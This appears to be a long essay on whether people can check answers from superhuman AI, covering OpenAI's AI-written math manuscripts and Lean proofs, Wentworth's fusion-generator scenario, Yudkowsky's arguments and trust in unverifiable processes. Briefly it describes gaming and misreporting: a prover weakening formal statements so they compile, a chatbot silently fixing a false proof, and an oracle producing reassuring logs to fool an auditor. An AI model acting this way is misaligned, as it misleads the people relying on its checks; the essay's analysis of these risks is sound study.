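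When the genie gives no answer, Aaronson treats its silence as valuable information, because it means that no such evidence exists. But this requires trusting the genie, because nobody can check that there was no location to give, even though anyone can check a location that it does give. Yudkowsky's verifier has the same weakness when it outputs a 0.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published something close to the output of Alice's oracle. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that an unreleased AI model wrote the 722 manuscripts, which claim progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one standard prompt, and a result took about three hours' worth of computing on average.

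These manuscripts differ from Alice's design in two important ways. People read them, whereas nobody would see her oracle's proofs. It's also uncertain whether people chose all the theorems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), a Spanish-language report, several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because some were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer a question from *Scientific American* about this.

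About 42% of the manuscripts' main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to the repository's figure, which Infobae quotes. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the others may contain errors.

The famous results are divided in much the same way. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the 372 groups of results, chosen for the prominence of their problems, and labelled 19 as having a Lean proof of the main claim. The survey relied on AI readings of the manuscripts and Xie did not run Lean, so the labels show which proofs are available to check and not which have passed. These are some of them, as of 11 October:

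| Claimed result | Lean proof of the main claim, according to Xie |
|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture: certain problems are hard to solve even approximately | Yes |
| Multiplying large matrices takes roughly *n*^2.25 steps at most | Yes |
| Fractions approximate π no better than they approximate a typical number | Yes |
| Mahler's conjectures on the volumes of convex bodies | Only for symmetric bodies |
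| Hodge conjecture for one family of geometric objects (CM abelian varieties) | No |
| No program can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions | No |
| Kakeya problem in three and four dimensions: how large a set must be if it contains a line segment in every direction | No |

Outsiders have been able to repeat at least part of the machine check. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects to study their structure. In 40% of the proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer than it would have been without them, compared with 13% in Lean's human-written main library. This padding makes the proofs unpleasant to read but does not affect their validity.

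A formal certificate can be far longer than the argument it certifies. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof that another OpenAI model had produced earlier. Its Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. A computer checks the Lean version, so nobody has to read it.

Producing the certificate can still take less time than finding the proof. A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) repeats the company's figures of 88 hours for the proof and another 17 for the Lean version.

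### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person who types it in writes "some even number" instead of "every even number" by mistake, Lean will accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a complete proof.

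Real mistakes are subtler than this, and they are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI systems then found mistakes that the review had missed in 11 of the translations, so at least 22% were wrong. In another seven cases, the theorem was false as printed in the paper, usually because it lacked a trivial assumption. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 corrections of this kind. None of these statements comes from OpenAI's release, so the figures don't give its error rate. But these mistakes occurred even though the translators were trying to be faithful and had no reason to prefer an easy statement to a hard one.

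A system whose task is to produce a proof that Lean accepts may weaken the statement it was given, since a weaker statement is easier to prove. Even without any intention to cheat, a system that tries many versions and keeps one that compiles will favour versions weaker than the original. An author can guard against this by settling the formal statement before the system tries to prove it. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that stops to ask the author whenever a statement has more than one possible reading.

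A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper it accompanies is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave an OpenAI chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof that rewrites the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original gives 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, which someone could easily have taken as confirmation of the false one.

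Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work too. In one lemma, the paper claims a stronger bound than the Lean version proves. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. So a reader can rely on the Lean proof to know whether the theorem is true, provided the formal statement is right, but has to check any lemma borrowed from the paper separately.

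### What reviewers have found so far

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts on 7 October, the day after it published them. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean would have caught this sort of mistake, but Mowshowitz says that the three manuscripts belonged to a group without Lean proofs.

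OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts at the same time. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions.

Mowshowitz argues that the manuscripts must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more by now. This argument has some merit, but it works only if people have read the manuscripts closely, and some run to nearly 200 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs without Lean versions.

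The Hodge proof is an example of what happens without a machine check. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says the result simplifies his work. But 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, reported in late November that the proof was still unreviewed, and Kim wasn't sure that anyone understood it. He wanted to use the result, which came from a source with an impressive record, but had to choose between relying on it and waiting.

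Other AI systems can help mathematicians check the proofs. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI papers. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, though the papers' main conclusions survived. But in another case, OSVerify found an error that affected three places in an early draft of a proof after twelve rounds of checks with leading AI models had found nothing wrong.

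If each of those twelve rounds had an independent one-in-two chance of missing the error, all twelve would miss it only once in 4,096 tries. It is much more likely that such models are bad at noticing this error than that the misses were a coincidence, and in that case further rounds would have added little. The coin tosses in Freivalds' test make its rounds independent, but there is no such guarantee when similar models are asked the same question again. But one case that somebody reported because it was striking can't establish how often this happens.

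Even a correct and machine-checked proof may contain more than its readers realise. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian report, describes a discovery that *New Scientist* had covered on 4 December. Independent researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one of OpenAI's papers also solved a harder problem about computer circuits than the one the model had been given. The surprise was pleasant, but the proof had been public for about two months before they noticed.

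### Superhuman does not mean unverifiable

The same model proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Hodge result on the same day, and no mathematician had proved either. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and then has only the formal statement and its definitions to check. Experts have to work through the Hodge proof line by line. This difference in how far people can check the two results has nothing to do with the model's ability.

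OpenAI can also make an answer uncheckable by withholding it. On 26 October it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders can't check the proof until OpenAI releases it.

An answer doesn't have to be superhuman to be impossible to check. Nobody can fully verify a club chess player's claim that a quiet move in the middle of a game is the best one on the board, or the hour of a birth that a relative wrote in the family Bible. The third step of the argument is therefore false for some superhuman answers and true for others. A user who wants a theorem can often insist on a formal proof and refuse to act without one. A patient who wants to know whether a new protein will cure a cancer can't do that, because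 the claim is about what happens in human bodies, which nobody can write as a formal statement for Lean to check.

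## What a passed check can leave out

A proof only has to establish its theorem, but devices, organisms and plans have many properties, and a check covers only those somebody thought to ask about.

Engineers can test the claim that a bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry by parking one on it. If the bridge holds, the claim is true. But the bridge's piers may also hold back the river and flood a village upstream, which the load test would not detect. A check can have a miss rate of zero for the claim it tests even when the answer is bad for some other reason.

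Suppose a device has 80 properties that nobody has examined, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. With only five unexamined properties, it is about 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can count a device's properties. But they show why better tests of the properties on the user's list may not make the device much safer if most of the risk comes from properties that aren't on it.

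### The fusion generator

The best-known example is *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* by John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth), who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He imagines asking GPT-N, a future GPT language model, to design a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in his garage. He builds the generator, finds that it works exactly as advertised, and shares the plans online. Soon the whole world has cheap, clean power.

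He never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator design into a bomb. GPT-N would have said yes, but nothing prompted it to mention the risk. Once the generator was in wide use, people eventually worked out how to do it, and from then on anyone could build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage.

GPT-N gave a correct answer here, and its user checked it in the most convincing way possible, by switching the generator on. He could also have gotten the warning by asking one more question, and a weapons physicist could probably have confirmed it. So he had the means to check but didn't know what to check.

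Wentworth draws two lessons from the story. One is that nobody can take back information once it is out, so it doesn't help much to limit an AI to actions that people can undo. An AI that shares no information is of little use to anyone. The other is that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions. He compares such a system to a table saw, which is safe only in careful hands. The dangers of a table saw are obvious, but people want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, where the dangers are least likely to be obvious. He pictures a two-year-old playing on top of the saw. (He also mentions saws that stop when skin touches the blade, so a designer can sometimes protect users from dangers they haven't thought about.)

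The scenario shows that such an omission is possible, but not that it is likely. Wentworth assumes that the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. The reactors most fusion researchers are working on hold so little fuel at a time that a fault tends to stop the reaction.

A standard list of questions may never be complete, even though adding the missing one is easy. In *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a LessWrong discussion, someone who had specified a reactor's radiation levels was asked whether he had also covered toxic chemicals, waste heat, and the effect of the big electromagnets on nearby electronics.

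A better fix is to ask an open question, such as "What is the worst that could happen if I publish this?", so that GPT-N has to look for dangers the user hasn't thought of. An expert can examine the answer if it describes a way to turn the generator into a bomb, but a reply that there is no serious danger gives the user nothing to examine, just as nobody can check the silence of Aaronson's genie. An open question would probably have prevented the disaster in the story, since GPT-N had the information about the bomb and would disclose it when asked. It gives much less protection if the system has also overlooked the danger or has a reason to hide it.

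### A human inventor could make the same mistake

A reader asked Wentworth whether the story needed GPT-N at all, since it could have been about a man who spends years in his garage, invents the generator himself, and never thinks of bombs. Wentworth more or less agreed. His main point was that the ability to notice subtle problems should keep up with the ability to build things. If a system can design machines far beyond what people know how to reason about, something has to be equally good at working out whether those machines will do what people intended.

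The reader thought that ordinary measures could reduce the problem. Inventors could take courses in anticipating unintended consequences, or give their plans to a group whose job is to look for flaws in them. But nothing could eliminate the problem, because no inventor, human or artificial, knows everything.

People have often overlooked dangers in their own inventions. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, lists asbestos, the insecticide DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, as products whose inventors meant to help. CFCs are the closest match for the generator. The refrigerants they replaced could poison people or catch fire, so everybody knew to ask about those dangers. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley showed an audience that the new gas was free of both by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. It passed both tests fairly,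 but only in 1974 did anyone look further up, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting to the stratosphere and destroying ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

Leaded petrol, another of Midgley's inventions, is a weaker example because people had asked the right question. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and some objected publicly in the 1920s after workers making the additive had died, but the industry went ahead anyway.

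The objection confirms that an answer can lead to disaster without agency, because GPT-N doesn't choose the design for its effects and isn't hiding anything. Nielsen (2025) similarly argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superhuman AI in general is the power it would give people, rather than the chance that it escapes their control. But the objection also removes the contrast between an oracle and a human inventor, at least for a single design. If both can overlook the bomb, the omission alone doesn't make the oracle's design riskier than the inventor's.

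A user who receives a finished answer may still learn less than one who works it out. Someone who spends twenty years building a fusion generator sees many versions fail, and some of those failures might suggest that it could be made into a bomb. Someone who receives the plans in an afternoon doesn't see those failures. The pace of discovery could matter too. Nielsen points out in *Which Future?* that people discovered the known dangers slowly, and that superhuman AI might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster, while society's defences would still change at the speed of its institutions. If one new technology in a thousand hides a catastrophe, going from ten new technologies a year to a thousand shortens the average wait for the first catastrophe from about a century to about a year.

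### A microbe made to order

In another forum discussion, someone asked whether it would help if an oracle automatically gave a detailed rationale for everything it told people. A commenter replied with the example of an oracle that designs a synthetic microbe to make healthy bacon. The oracle supplies the genome and a document explaining how the microbe works and why it is so good at making bacon. If the oracle were not friendly, the commenter wrote, you might wonder what else the microbe will do once you create it.

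The document may be entirely accurate, but it is about bacon because that was what the question asked about. The commenter also considered a fuller record of every design the oracle had looked at and why it rejected the others, but thought this would be far more than people could check. The person who had raised the idea then suggested a separate auditing program to read the oracle's logs and answer questions about them. The commenter worried that the oracle might reason in a way that produced reassuring logs.

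The microbe could be dangerous even without an oracle working against its users, though both the original doubt about the microbe and the worry about the logs assume one. Even if nobody designed it to do harm, the microbe might survive outside the factory or pass its new genes to other bacteria. Unlike the generator, it can copy itself, so a single careless release might be enough. If the oracle has no agency, an honest auditor could at least report which side effects the oracle had considered, and biologists could start with the ones missing from the list. They might still miss something, but no opponent would have chosen what to leave off the list.

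### Yudkowsky's general argument

Yudkowsky made a general argument out of such worries in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the newer name of the Singularity Institute.) Three consecutive points on the list fit together as follows:

- Point 28: an AGI is smarter than people in the field where they use it. It considers options that they don't, so they can't check all of those options or foresee all the consequences of its outputs.
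- Point 29: before an output has its real consequences, it passes through the world, which people know only in part. So they can't tell whether the consequences will be good by inspecting the output.
- Point 30: a plan that achieves something people can't do today relies on facts they don't know. Their own knowledge is therefore not enough to work out everything the plan will do.

He concludes that no AGI output is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to use because people have checked it. He argues that if people can fully understand in advance the effects of an AI's plans in some field, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field.

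In point 36, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even if the design was correct and complete, they would not understand why the air comes out cold, because it relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then. An air conditioner compresses a vapour, which heats up and then loses that heat outdoors. When the fluid expands and evaporates indoors, it gets cold. Yudkowsky uses the example mainly to argue that a superhuman AI could manipulate human minds, which people also understand poorly, but it applies equally to machines.

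The thirteenth-century owners could still check that the machine did what its maker had promised by feeling the cold air from the vent, even if they couldn't explain how it worked. But that check would not reveal side effects. If the machine contained CFCs, its owners would not know that the gas could damage the ozone layer, and the engineers who built such machines in the 1950s did not know either.

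### Which effects have to be foreseeable?

Nobody can foresee all the effects of anything. An engineer can't predict which couples will meet on a bridge, but that is no reason to delay building it. Being unable to foresee every effect of a design doesn't imply being unable to foresee the effects that matter, and only the second is a reason to refuse the design. Points 28 and 30 are about *all* the consequences. Point 29 is the stronger claim that people can't tell whether the consequences will be good, and it needs more support than people's partial knowledge of the world.

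Sometimes people can rule out one terrible effect without knowing most of the others. Nielsen recalls that in 1946 physicists seriously investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They could rule this out without predicting everything a bomb would do, by showing that burning nitrogen would lose energy faster than it released it and therefore go out. They correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not catch fire.

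Eight years later, American bomb designers expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The bomb contained lithium-6, which they had counted on to contribute to the explosion, and lithium-7, which they thought would do nothing. The lithium-7 reacted too and more than doubled the yield. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and Nielsen reports many deaths, though the number is disputed.

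The designers of Castle Bravo knew that the size of the explosion mattered, but they miscalculated it because of one false belief about a material they had put in the bomb. So knowing which effects to ask about isn't enough if the calculation rests on an unnoticed mistake. The nitrogen calculation could have contained such a mistake too, and a safety margin protects only against mistakes smaller than the margin.

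To conclude from partial ignorance that people can't recognise a safe plan, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that the dangerous effects are likely to be among those nobody can predict. Point 30 makes this plausible for a plan that depends on many unknown facts. It is much less plausible for a plan that depends on one, because the oracle can state that fact and people can test it separately. A teacher with a pump could have shown thirteenth-century visitors that a gas warms when compressed and cools when it expands. They would then have understood much more about the air conditioner before anyone switched it on. Explaining a plan with a thousand such facts might take longer than its users are willing to wait.

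In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion as clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking a piece of research or engineering is much easier than producing it in almost every field. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that most of his views would match Christiano's if he also believed that checking solutions is generally easy.

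An example from the forum debate helps explain how experienced people can disagree about this. Someone building an app hires a contractor, who sends back a large amount of code. The buyer wants to know whether the code does its job and whether it has security holes. A few hours of ordinary use will largely answer the first question, but the second depends on everything an attacker might type. If the code takes just two 64-bit numbers as input, there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Software tools can prove some claims about all inputs at once, but the buyer then has to write down exactly what "no security holes" means, which can be as much work as writing the code.

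Christiano's claim is convincing when a check only tests whether something does what its user asked, and his examples from experience are probably mostly of this kind. It is less convincing when the check has to cover everything else, which is where the fusion generator and the microbe go wrong.

### How engineers make designs reviewable

Human engineers can't foresee every effect of their designs either, and they deal with this partly by choosing designs that are easier to review. They use standard parts whose faults are well known, and divide a large machine into sections that affect each other only in a few specified ways. They simulate the loads and add a safety margin, and they may reject a clever design because a plainer one is easier to inspect. Another participant in the forum debate argued that creators generally have an advantage over checkers, because they can stay within the part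 of the field they understand, while checkers have to deal with whatever arrives.

Engineers can also limit harm whose cause they haven't predicted. A fuse melts when the current gets too high, whether the cause is a faulty kettle or a mouse in the wiring. A boiler's safety valve opens at a set pressure, no matter what raised it. But somebody has to know that current or pressure needs limiting. The thermostat and fuse in a 1950s refrigerator couldn't prevent its refrigerant from damaging the ozone layer, a danger nobody knew about yet.

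People could ask the same of an oracle. In the LessWrong discussion about the reactor, someone suggested giving the AI smaller jobs, such as designing a reactor that will likely work or building its auxiliary power system from a given set of parts, and having people check each result. Checking would catch many mistakes, and smaller jobs would leave less room for large surprises. People might still miss the bomb, since the magnets, the fuel supply and the casing could each pass inspection and become dangerous only when someone puts them together. Nielsen uses the word "dysergy" for discoveries that are only moderately worrying individually but much worse in combination.

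A user who insists on a simple design may also have to give up some of the performance that made the oracle attractive. That would often be worthwhile, and a superhuman system could still produce such a design. A design can be hard to find but easy to review once found, like the two factors of Mersenne's number, though not every problem will have a solution of that kind.

### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

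When an oracle's answer is a computer program, a theorem that the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 might seem to show that checking is hopeless. The theorem is about the behaviour of programs, meaning which outputs they produce for which inputs. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

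Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that can determine whether any program will ever print the word "boom". Take any program P and an input for it, and write a new program that runs P on that input, keeping its output hidden, and then prints "boom". The new program prints "boom" only if P eventually finishes, so running the checker on it would determine whether P finishes on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

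The theorem rules out a procedure that always finishes and is right about every possible program. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print 4 will never print "boom". A checker may also answer "don't know", and its user can refuse any program that gets this answer. Similarly, the Linux operating system lets users run small programs inside its core only if its verifier can show that they will finish and stay within their permitted memory. This excludes some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite in a form the verifier can check.

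Programmers can do the same on a larger scale. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. The team had planned the code with the proof in mind and avoided language features that would have made the proof harder. A user could reasonably demand that an oracle write its programs this way and supply the proofs as certificates.

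Even the seL4 proof doesn't cover how long operations take, and it assumes that the processor works as described. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that lets an attacker work out secret data from tiny differences in timing, even when the program under attack contains no error in the usual sense. The gap arose because specifications described what programs should compute and left out what their timing could reveal, not because of Rice's theorem.

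### Wireless chips that their makers cannot explain

Engineers already build devices they don't fully understand. *AI's Strange Chip Designs Are Faster, Smarter, and Game-Changing* (SciTechDaily, January 2025), a reprint of a Princeton University press release, describes AI-designed wireless chips with random-looking patterns of metal. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," said Kaushik Sengupta, the professor who led the work.

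*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), an earlier paper on this method, explains how it works. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape and adjust it. The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict how any flat pattern of metal on a chip would transmit and reflect signals. The network replaces slow simulations, so a program can search far more patterns for one that behaves as the engineers want. The researchers used the method to design a piece of metal that carries the signal out of an amplifier, the part of a wireless device that strengthens a signal before it goes to the antenna.

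The paper's abstract reports that the amplifier worked from 30 to 94 gigahertz, an unusually wide range. Its maximum output was between about 47 and 89 milliwatts, and its efficiency between 16% and 24.7%. It also carried data at several gigabits per second. The abstract gives no figures for aging, heat tolerance, or interference with other equipment. That is normal for a prototype meant to show that a design method works, but the claim that such chips "work better" applies only to the quantities the researchers chose to measure.

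A second group, at the University of Southern California, gets similar results without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), a university news article, describes Vinay Chenna's program, which divides a chip's metal layers into tiny pixels and begins with a simple shape such as a spiral. The program adds or removes metal at random, runs a full simulation after each change, and keeps the change only if performance improves. A single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts. A commercial manufacturer has produced the chips, and one set of amplifiers reached an efficiency of more than 30%.

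Chenna told Gruet that his team can't explain why these shapes work. Neither can his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years. The program that produced the shapes just flips pixels and compares numbers, so a design can be hard to understand even when the process behind it has no agency.

A reader of the SciTechDaily article asked how the method could make anyone more productive if people have to oversee designs they can't understand. Oversight is necessary, since Sengupta said the AI sometimes produces faulty arrangements that human designers have to correct. They can do this because the laws of electromagnetism are well known. A simulator can calculate what a strange pattern of metal will do, and instruments can confirm it on the finished chip. The engineers do lack a short explanation of why one shape works better than another. The thirteenth-century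 owners of the air conditioner couldn't have simulated their machine, because they didn't know the laws that govern it.

A performance test leaves much of a chip's design undetermined. *Algorithmic Design of Nonintuitive On-Chip Multilayered Passive Networks* describes how random search can produce several different layouts with nearly identical performance. The paper presents this as a way to disguise how a chip works. Layouts that all pass the same test might still differ in anything the test doesn't measure.

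How much this matters depends on where the chip is used. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million project, led by Sengupta, with possible uses that include self-driving cars and health care. Before selling a car, its maker would test how the radar chip would behave after ten years of hot summers and cold winters. Engineers know what to look for because electronics have failed in cars before, but nobody has that kind of experience with a garage fusion generator or a microbe that makes bacon.

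## When a track record or a trial can replace a check

In October 1846 William Morton, a dentist in Boston, gave a patient ether before an operation, and within months surgeons in Europe were using it. Scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Aspirin had been on sale since 1899 when the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it relieves pain by blocking the production of chemicals called prostaglandins.

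Medicines like these are the best reply to the fifth step of the argument, the claim that an oracle can't be safe in the way a reference work is because people will rely on answers they can't check. People rely on many things they can neither check nor understand, and mostly come to no harm.

Ether is only a partial counterexample, because surgeons who couldn't explain it could still watch the patient fall asleep and wake up. In 1846 they couldn't check whether it would do damage years later or kill the occasional patient who reacted badly, and they found out by using it. A check comes before anyone relies on an answer, whereas in a trial a few people rely on it first and everyone else learns from what happens to them. The other substitute for a check is the source's track record, and a famous dispute in mathematics was about whether that sort of evidence is good enough.

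### A proof too long to read

The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that was short enough for anyone in the field to read, yet mathematicians accepted it for over a decade, according to Quanta Magazine (2023). Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that Kempe freed up a colour by swapping two colours along a chain of regions, then did the same along another chain, but the first swap can scramble the second chain.

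Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They compiled a list of more than a thousand patches of regions, at least one of which this map would have to contain, and used a computer to show that none of them could occur in it, so no such map exists. Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* puts the work at more than 1,000 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

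The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that this changed what a proof is. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) sets out his argument. A traditional proof convinces its readers, can be written out in a formal language, and can be surveyed, meaning that a mathematician can go through its steps. Nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof in a lifetime. Mathematicians trusted the computer's part because of what they knew about computers, much as a chemist trusts a thermometer. Tymoczko concluded that they had run an experiment and knew the theorem from experience, as people know the results of physics.

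Several philosophers disagreed with Tymoczko. Paul Teller thought he had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that calculation by hand also depends partly on experience, so the computer had introduced nothing new. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience, but denied that this makes their knowledge less certain, since a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

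Prawitz's point matters most for oracles, because someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know how often such answers are wrong, not whether to call the process an experiment. Appel remembered an early talk about the proof where people over forty couldn't believe that a computer's proof was right, while the younger listeners felt that way about 700 pages of hand calculations.

The younger group had a point. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, who produced a simpler computer proof in the 1990s, wrote that doubts about the original lingered partly because it used a computer and partly because the part meant for checking by hand was so tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. In the early 1980s, an engineering student named Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the hand-checked part, and Appel and Haken repaired it.

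Gonthier points out that running the same program again would have added little, because the most common computer error is a programmer's mistake, which recurs on every run. Appel suggested that worried readers write their own program. This is a better check, but it would still miss an error if both programmers had misread the same input.

Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in 2005. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) explains that nobody has to read its 60,000 lines, because a program checks them. The theorem now has a certificate, so it is no longer an example of relying on an answer without a full check, but it was one for nearly thirty years, and the people who relied on it turned out to be right. Little depended on it, though, since a mapmaker could have used a fifth colour if four weren't enough. The certificate also doesn't explain much about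 why the theorem is true, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the mathematicians Carsten Thomassen and Mikkel Thorup still think there must be a simpler reason.

### Trusting a process instead of following it

Scientists face Tymoczko's problem whenever they run a large computer simulation, because nobody can go through all its steps. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) call such a process epistemically opaque and argue that people can still be justified in believing its results.

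They build on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't follow the process. One lucky success doesn't make a process reliable. In Goldman's example, a good cup from an espresso machine today suggests a good cup tomorrow only if the machine is reliable.

Traditional reliabilism doesn't require people to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, does, and they describe four kinds of evidence:

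- Verification and validation: engineers test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements of the real world.
- Robustness: researchers see whether models with different structures give the same result.
- History: they look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge whether the assumptions and results are reasonable. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence on its own.

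Their example of robustness is a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other moved whole populations between regions. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of people affected was 5% to 10% larger in the regional simulation because it treated people within a region as mixing evenly. The comparison therefore gave good support for the predicted timing but weaker support for the predicted size.

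An oracle could earn trust in these ways too, though less easily. Validation works only for answers that somebody can eventually compare with the world. If several oracles learned from the same texts, their agreement may just mean that they share a mistake. Experts can't judge well whether an answer is reasonable when it goes far beyond what they know.

Durán and Formanek also warn that a method with a good history in one field may fail in another. This is more of a problem for an oracle than for an epidemic model, because people can ask an oracle about anything. An answer about an unusual protein can be classed with all the oracle's answers, with its answers about chemistry, or with its answers about proteins unlike any in the textbooks. The error rate may differ for each class, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing among them, which philosophers call the generality problem. Durán and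 Formanek acknowledge that the evidence for reliability must itself come from reliable sources, and that they can't say where that chain ends.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman considered the user's side of the problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a novice hears two experts disagree and can't judge what either is saying. He thought the novice could still look at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, and each expert's credentials, reasons for bias, and track record.

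Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Goldman noticed that agreement counts for little if the people who agree aren't independent. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes provide no more evidence than one, and the same would be true of a thousand copies of one AI model. A system that has learned to write well may also answer objections smoothly whether or not it is right.

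A track record is the most useful kind of evidence here because a novice can sometimes judge it without expertise. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Today only someone who knows astronomy can assess that claim, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see whether it was right. If an astronomer has correctly predicted fifty eclipses, novices have good reason to believe the next prediction.

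Answers that people can check may justify relying on some that they can't yet check. If an astronomer has correctly predicted fifty eclipses, people have reason to trust the next prediction, because one eclipse is much like another. The same record would be poor evidence for the astronomer's theory that a comet caused the plague.

### AlphaFold's blind tests

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has one of the best track records of any AI system. It predicts the three-dimensional shape that a chain of amino acids will fold into, which a laboratory may need months or years to determine. Nobody can follow in detail how its neural network gets from the amino acid sequence to the shape.

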